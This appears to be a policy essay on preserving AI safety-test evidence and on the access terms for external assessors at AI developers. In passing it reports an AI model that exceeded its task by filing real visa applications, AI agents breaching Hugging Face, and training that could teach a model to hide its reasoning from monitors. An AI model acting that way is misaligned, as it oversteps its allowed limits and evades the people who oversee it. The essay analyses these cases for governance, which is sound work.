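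Months can pass between a test and the public disclosure of what went wrong in it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. A company that deleted its test logs after 90 days would have lost the May runs by the end of August.

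The reporting duties also miss some incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought it far from clear whether the breach triggered any of the three state laws. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The European Union's AI Act goes further on evidence. According to AI Investigations, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents without altering the evidence, though it doesn't specify how.

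The US government has started to fill the gap, but mostly in reporting. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

Even a strict incident law would not cover most of the evidence behind a safety case. T-08 was an ordinary test with an unwelcome result, and nobody would call it an incident, so a duty to preserve records has to cover the tests themselves.

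### The litigation hold as a model

Under American law, companies already have a similar duty. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which can be months before anyone files one. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend ordinary deletion. They identify which employees and systems have relevant material, tell those employees to keep it, and have the IT department switch off automatic deletion until the dispute ends.

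Rule 37(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* covers electronic records that disappear anyway. It does not create the duty to preserve, which comes from judge-made law. As Grimm (2015) explains, a court must find three things before it can impose sanctions:

- The party should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation.
- The party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
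- Further discovery cannot restore or replace it.

If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures that go no further than needed to cure the harm. Harsher measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, several federal appeals courts had held before the 2015 amendment that negligence could be enough for that presumption. The amendment did not change the law for physical evidence.

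The amendment also removed an excuse that would have suited AI developers well. A marked-up copy of the rule on e-Discovery Team, a website for lawyers, shows the change. The old text generally protected a party that lost information through the "routine, good faith operation" of its computer system. Under the current text, protection depends on whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve the information, and leaving a 90-day deletion schedule running after the duty has begun is hard to call reasonable.

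For safety cases, the duty to preserve records needs to start earlier. A developer may never expect a lawsuit over T-08, so the hold should begin when the developer opens the register entry. It should last for some years after the developer withdraws the system, because harm can come to light late. A rule for AI could also list the six records in the table above, which would leave less room for dispute than a requirement to take "reasonable steps".

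The test of whether a party can replace lost information also needs adapting, since a developer that has lost a transcript will probably offer to run the evaluation again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second run gives different answers. Even without that randomness, small rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is can change the text. Deterministic inference controls for both, so that the same model, input and settings give the same output. With it, an assessor could rerun a question from T-08 and compare the answer with the transcript word for word. This works much less well for an agent that used live websites, because the sites will have changed, and it can't recreate a trial with human novices.

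### Proving that nobody changed the files

A rerun is useful only if the assessor has the right model. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, observes that the tools for inspecting a model may be open source, but outsiders cannot confirm that they are using the system the developer tested, or that the transcript is complete. A product called "Model 4.5" today may be a different model tomorrow under the same name. Proprietary operating systems are also partly secret, but Tang says each component normally carries a hash, so anyone can tell whether two copies have the same content.

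A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a good modern formula. An assessor can use this to check T-08 as follows:

1. On the day the test ends, the developer computes a hash of each transcript, the model snapshot and the configuration file.
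2. It puts those hashes in a list and computes one hash of the whole list.
3. It publishes that single hash, or sends it to the assessor, so that a dated copy exists outside its control.
4. When the review begins, it gives the assessor the list and the files.
5. The assessor recomputes the hash of the list and compares it with the published one. If they match, nobody has changed the list since publication.
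6. The assessor recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. A mismatch identifies a file that somebody changed, though not who did it or why.

The published hash reveals almost nothing about the transcripts. If a record is very short, though, an outsider could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can mix a long random number into the record before hashing it, and reveal the number later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties that such a commitment needs: hiding, which means that it leaks nothing about the content, and binding, which means that the developer can't later claim that it stood for something else.

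Publishing the hashes is essential because someone who controls the storage could change a record and recompute every hash that depends on it, as *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges of its own design. An earlier copy of the hashes held elsewhere would expose the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes services that anchor hashes to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, but emailing the hash to a regulator would do nearly as well. The paper says a match proves only that a particular file existed in that form by that date. If somebody edited a transcript before hashing it, the edited version will pass every check.

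To deal with this, Tang proposes recording the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code ran there. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI verification institute, used such a system at Google to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and model weights went in. AVERI kept its questions secret and Google its weights, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

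Interviews and live testing can use a simpler precaution from *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), in which the auditor's software and the developer's software each keep and sign a running hash of their exchange. Each new hash includes the previous one, so neither side can later remove an awkward question without breaking the chain.

Users still need to know that the released model is the one that was tested. Tang proposes that developers publish an identity hash for every version they release and place a matching copy in escrow, to be opened on a schedule set in advance. The copy could be opened, for example, once public models exceed it on every tracked risk. That may be years after the release decision, so it would be better to let a cleared assessor check the released model's hash beforehand.

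### Checking a sample of transcripts

A computer can recompute the hashes of a hundred thousand files quickly, so an assessor who holds all the files should check every one. Sampling suits slower work, such as comparing transcripts with the original server logs to see whether anyone edited the transcripts before they were hashed. It also helps when the developer will release only a few hazardous transcripts.

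Suppose somebody altered 5% of a large set of transcripts. If an assessor picks 60 at random, the chance that all of them are unaltered is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the assessor will find at least one altered transcript about 95% of the time.

| Share of transcripts altered | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
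| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

The last two rows are worrying because a developer that wanted to hide one success in a thousand attempts would need to alter only one transcript, and a sample of 60 would probably miss it. The assessor should therefore read every transcript near the danger threshold and sample only the rest. The figures also assume that the assessor recognises every altered transcript in the sample. If the comparison reveals only half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

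The assessor must choose the sample, and only after the developer has committed to the list. A developer that knows in advance which 60 transcripts the assessor will read can alter any of the others without being caught.

### Runs that never entered the register

Suppose an engineer tried the bioweapon questions with a different training method, got a high score and never recorded the run in the register. No sample drawn from the register, however large, can include that run. Hashes don't help either, because nobody hashed the files. A sealed environment wouldn't have recorded the run, because the engineer did it outside that environment.

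A test run missing from the register will still have left traces in records that people keep for other reasons. Scheduling software logs each job, a cloud provider sends a bill, and a contractor who graded the answers sends an invoice. If the tests in the register should have used about 1,200 chip-hours in March and the bill for the testing account shows 1,500, the assessor can ask for the list of jobs behind the bill. If the list includes a job of 300 chip-hours on 12 March with no register entry, the developer has to explain it, though it may have been a crash or an unrelated experiment.

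Totals will not reveal a small test. Five hundred questions with ten attempts each, at 2,000 tokens an attempt, use ten million tokens and would cost about $100 at $10 per million. To find a run that size, the assessor needs a log of every time somebody loaded the model, which a computer can match against the register line by line. The developer may control the log too, especially if it owns the data centre, so it should send a hash of the log to an outsider every day. An engineer could still hide a test by labelling the job as something else.

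Extra training also leaves traces. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes making a cryptographic commitment at each training step, so that verifiers can link any later snapshot to the record. An assessor who found a snapshot that matched no recorded step would then have reason to ask where it came from.

Outside organisations sometimes have the best record of an event. The State Department should have its own record of the 20 visa applications, regardless of what Anthropic kept. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents partly from companies that AI agents had broken into. No outside organisation observes a test that stays inside the developer's network. If the test's computing logs are also missing, the assessor will have to ask the people who ran it what happened.

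## Access by agreement and control over what assessors publish

Assessors need access to the company to question the people responsible for a test or check computing logs against the evidence register. Unless the law requires the company to give access, they get it by agreement. The agreement sets what they can see, how long their access lasts, whom they can talk to and often what they can publish.

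These agreements used to commit the parties to very little. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic.

### What each level of access lets an assessor conclude

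*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what assessors can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. With black-box access, assessors can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. With white-box access, they can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. Grey-box access falls in between, and might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

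The paper groups these into three access levels, which its authors believe correspond to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means in practice. The last column below applies the levels to the biological-weapons example.

| Level | Model access and information | When it might suit | What the assessor could check |
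|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | Whether the model fails the proxy tasks when the assessor prompts it |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capability | Also whether the developer's own tests were a serious attempt to find the ability |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Also whether extra training brings out the ability, because the assessor can do the training |

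Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because assessors with more time and context can rerun a test that gives a surprising result. Assessors often have very little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. The longest assessments in the paper's classification last more than 20 working days.

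These levels describe what an assessor receives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly.
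- At AAL-3, they take still fewer assumptions for granted, and cover more of the company's systems and processes.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out the possibility that the company deceived them about something material.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice as AAL-1 and said that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, auditors of the biological-weapons claim could honestly write that the model failed the tests they ran and that the developer told them of no test it had passed, but they could not rule out that it had passed a test they weren't told about.

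Reviewers with only public information are even worse off. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risks from one of its models. The reviewers found that the conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence, which they could not inspect. They asked for a third party to get all the non-public data behind the decision, along with answers to follow-up questions.

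### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail.

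The review began on 20 August, and METR published it ten weeks later. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, a version with its planned redactions, and a critical review by an internal team. Anthropic also shared sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR and Anthropic could talk in a shared Slack channel.

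METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. This was a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. For example, METR wanted to know that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability
- the reasoning text METR saw was the raw text and not a summary
- METR knew about any special tools or settings needed to get the model's best performance
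- Anthropic had withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to make them available to employees, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring but limited to what that employee knew.

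METR learned more from a follow-up question. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but an assessor who sent a questionnaire and could not follow up would have relied on it.

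METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, though this comparison affected METR's view of what Opus 4 could do.

Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought the redactions were small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in its final report that METR had seen the computing estimate, although the figure stayed secret. Anthropic had a right to review METR's text before publication, which METR understood as a check for confidential information. Anthropic made no changes.

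METR agreed that the risk was very low, so this review could not show what would happen if an assessor disagreed with the company. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which also used non-public material, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. An assessor whose access depends on a company's consent can therefore publish an unwelcome finding, at least if the company is willing to tolerate it.

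### Four companies and the option to leave

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR got similar material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

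In return, any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its information. This creates the same problem as reporting only the best five of ten tests, except that whole companies could be left out. Suppose six companies join a pilot and two leave after reading embarrassing private reports. Every statement about the other four may be true, but the public report will make the industry look safer than it is. The assessor also has to write the private reports knowing that a company might leave, even if none does.

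The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It needed a relatively strong reason to object to a redaction, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

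Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, though a reader can't tell whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know which of the four companies to visit first. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### The Hugging Face investigation

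After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. According to Reuters, they were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have had only the incomplete set.

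Even six days was too short for three people to read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In practice, reading time limited their access as well as permission did.

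OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually received. They also said that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The changes of emphasis are the hardest for readers to assess because, unlike redactions, they are not marked in the text. An appendix could include the developer's comments on tone and the assessor's replies.

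Richard Blumenthal, a US senator, was unhappy with the terms of the investigation. In a letter of 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided only one week of data (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the posts went back weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything, and whether they had seen the logs for the whole period.

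The senator's complaint is compatible with the researchers' praise, because the researchers may have had good access to the week they examined and none to the weeks before it. A week of data could be enough to reconstruct the attack, but it can't support a claim about how often OpenAI's agents had behaved this way. On that question, the restriction would be a scope limitation, meaning one that keeps an auditor from evidence needed for an opinion.

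METR and Redwood ran a second project at OpenAI that summer, with nearly the opposite balance of access and publication. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

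OpenAI got a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Deep access had helped OpenAI find and repair problems, but it did almost nothing to help outsiders judge the September launch.

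### Promises of independence and the dispute over publication

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both promising more. Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Apollo Research argued for placing evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing just before release comes too late to catch risks from a company's internal use of its model. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo argued that tests of the final model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

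On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what qualifications the auditor needs, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could hire an assessor, give them access to one system for a week, keep the report secret and still claim to have honoured the accord.

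The assessors had meanwhile set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

In October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. By the 8th, Anthropic's position had reportedly shifted in talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

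Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

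The two replies left different gaps. Anthropic's approval right over new assessors could stop a report altogether, and a new assessor may be the one most likely to notice something the others have got used to. OpenAI's redaction right is narrower, but its effect depends heavily on what the company can call confidential.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication would address the ten-week gap after the monitoring project.

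### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, six METR employees would have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

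Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly scoped investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the assessor can publicly challenge redactions | None named in the report |
| 3 | Close to that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

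METR's access is the closest of these arrangements to AAL-2, because its staff can look for evidence themselves instead of waiting for Anthropic to send it. This access may still fall short of the comprehensive information that Charnock and colleagues require for AL3, since METR cannot see the model's architecture. That exclusion will matter little for most questions about safety practices, but it would matter if the argument depended on how the model reasons, for example if a new design let it reason more without writing anything down.

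SecureBio's place in the first tier is more awkward because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish a review of some of the gravest claims in any safety case. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Starting a new partner on limited terms is sensible, but SecureBio then knows that its first report will affect whether it gets better ones. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by stating its criteria in advance and not basing them on what SecureBio finds.

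On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report. The first came out five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the reviews may not be a good test of what six people inside the company can find out.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models.

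| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
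| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, a large number of past transcripts and safety case documentation. Six weeks is generous by the standards of Charnock and colleagues, and the information goes well beyond AL1. But the model access that Transluce lists is still black-box, and Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

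Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This rule is useful and takes little effort to follow. If OpenAI refuses to share the raw transcripts of one test, readers will at least know which test to ask about. Such disclosure would have answered Senator Blumenthal's main question before he wrote his letter.

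The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. So the public could hear nothing about an internal model's failure until OpenAI released the model, even if the committee already knew. This limit is serious because internal use was a large part of Apollo's reason for wanting assessors inside companies.

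Apollo's terms are tighter in some ways. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is useful, though an outsider would struggle to enforce it.

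OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in 2025 with an open call for volunteers. Under OpenAI's rule, an engineer with important evidence whom management did not think to list would have to let the company know they wanted to talk, and the most useful witness may be such an engineer.

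Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. They can also ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally. This lets the company correct a rumour, but the company may also replace an engineer's frank remark with a carefully worded position.

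According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine also criticised OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. Some variation is reasonable, because a group studying a model's internals needs different things from a group reading old transcripts. Different rules on speaking to staff or challenging redactions are much harder to justify, because every assessor needs to be able to do both.

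Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Both judgements seem right. If an embedded assessor is defined as having access close to an employee's, Transluce's staff will not be embedded assessors, although they will work in OpenAI's offices.

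### Trade secrets and the right to dispute a redaction

Companies have good reasons to fear leaks. When a company spends billions on training, even one paragraph about its methods could be worth a lot to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to words can help somebody work out its size and design, and that assessors who visit several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

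Most of these dangers concern what assessors might take away or let slip. Other industries limit this risk with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, escorts, and logs of who opened which file. Assessors can also restrict their own staff. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. It trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. This rule protects the companies, but it also prevents researchers from raising a finding in an interview if it was left out of the official report.

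Assessors, like developers, have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and looks to cryptography and secure hardware for solutions. AVERI's pilot at Google, in which neither side saw the other's secrets, is an early example. An assessor who has to work on the developer's laptops needs this kind of protection, or at least a written promise that nobody will copy the questions.

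The hardest cases arise when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. An estimate of the increase in computing power behind Claude Opus 4 was commercially sensitive, but it also helped METR judge what the model could do. Protecting every trade secret would have kept METR from seeing the estimate, and publishing every relevant fact would have revealed it to Anthropic's competitors.

Under the emerging compromise, the assessor can see confidential information, the developer can remove it from the public version, and the assessor can say publicly if they think the removal was wrong. Suppose a developer deletes the score for test T-08 in the register, which crossed the danger threshold, and says that the score would reveal a training method. The assessor could write: "The developer removed a result that is important to our conclusion. We do not accept the reason given." This would alert a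 regulator to the disputed removal without revealing the method to competitors.

The more readily an assessor would make such a statement, the more its absence can reassure readers. Suppose, for illustration, that developers redact something important without good reason in 10% of reports, and that assessors never object to a proper redaction. If assessors have no right to object, a report without an objection still has a 10% chance of containing such an unjustified redaction. If they would object in 90% of the unjustified cases, that chance falls to about 1%. If they would object in only 30%, it falls only to about 7%.

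METR admitted that it set a high bar for objecting to redactions in the four-company pilot. This matters because each public objection uses up goodwill with the developer, which gives an assessor who values the relationship a reason to keep quiet. A review could reduce that pressure by requiring every report to state, in fixed wording, whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions and whether the assessor agrees with the reasons. The assessor would then have to make a false statement to spare the developer, which is much harder than keeping quiet.

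The right to object also covers only what the assessor has seen. It would not have exposed the missing weeks in the Hugging Face data unless somebody already knew about them. The statement on redactions should therefore be published with a list of refused requests, like the one Transluce plans to publish.

Someone with authority should also read the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. Having a board committee read the report is better than having no one do so, but its members oversee the company whose secrets they are protecting. A regulator, or an independent person with clearance, could settle a disputed redaction with less at stake.

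Delaying publication can hide a finding almost as well as redacting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that somebody could exploit right away. But the period should have a fixed end, and the assessor should retest the repair before the developer can cite it in a safety case. If a release decision falls within the period, whoever makes it should have the full finding, even if the public has to wait.

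### Who pays and who chooses

The usual worry about outside reviewers is that the developer pays them. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

METR took no payment, which removed one reason to please the developer, but it still found that its need for good relations affected its decisions. An assessor that wants to study a developer's future models needs the developer to keep granting access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

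The developers also choose their assessors, and the Transluce agreement requires OpenAI's approval for individual staff. Screening people for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a developer could also use the screening to exclude a known critic. The developer should therefore have to give its reason for each refusal, and the assessor should be free to publish the number of refusals.

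Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. These measures would help with financial dependence, but auditors' dependence on developers for access needs a separate remedy. One option is a multi-year agreement that the developer cannot end because of a finding.

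In October, the companies were discussing whether to prevent leaks by barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make the dependence worse, because it would tie those people more closely to a single company and leave fewer of them able to notice that its practices were worse than a competitor's. A ban on sharing particular technical details would do less damage.

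None of these terms lets an assessor insist on further access. When METR and Redwood found gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts, they could point them out, but they needed another invitation from OpenAI to see the rest.

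## Legal powers to demand documents and inspect models

Several public bodies in Europe and the United States can compel a developer to hand over records, but hardly any private assessors can. A useful question about each power below is whether it could reveal T-08, the bioweapon test that had unwelcome results and that the safety case does not cite.

### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR reference for laboratory staff, these duties bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

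Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a company to supply the technical documentation it must keep under the Act, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its work.

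The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and it made its first binding requests that month. Suppose it asked a developer for the results of every biological-weapons test on a model, including tests that the developer had stopped or thought invalid. A reply without T-08 would be incomplete, and the developer would risk a fine. If the Commission asked only for "the evaluations supporting your risk assessment", the developer could properly leave T-08 out. Officials who are unsure what to ask for would benefit from requesting the evidence register first.

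Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert. The Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets other software send prompts to a model.) The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf, so a private assessor can get compulsory access, but only if the Commission has chosen them.

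An expert with API access could repeat the bioweapon questions with ordinary prompting. Repeating T-08 would require training the model further, and Article 92 does not mention training. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers training, but a developer could dispute that.

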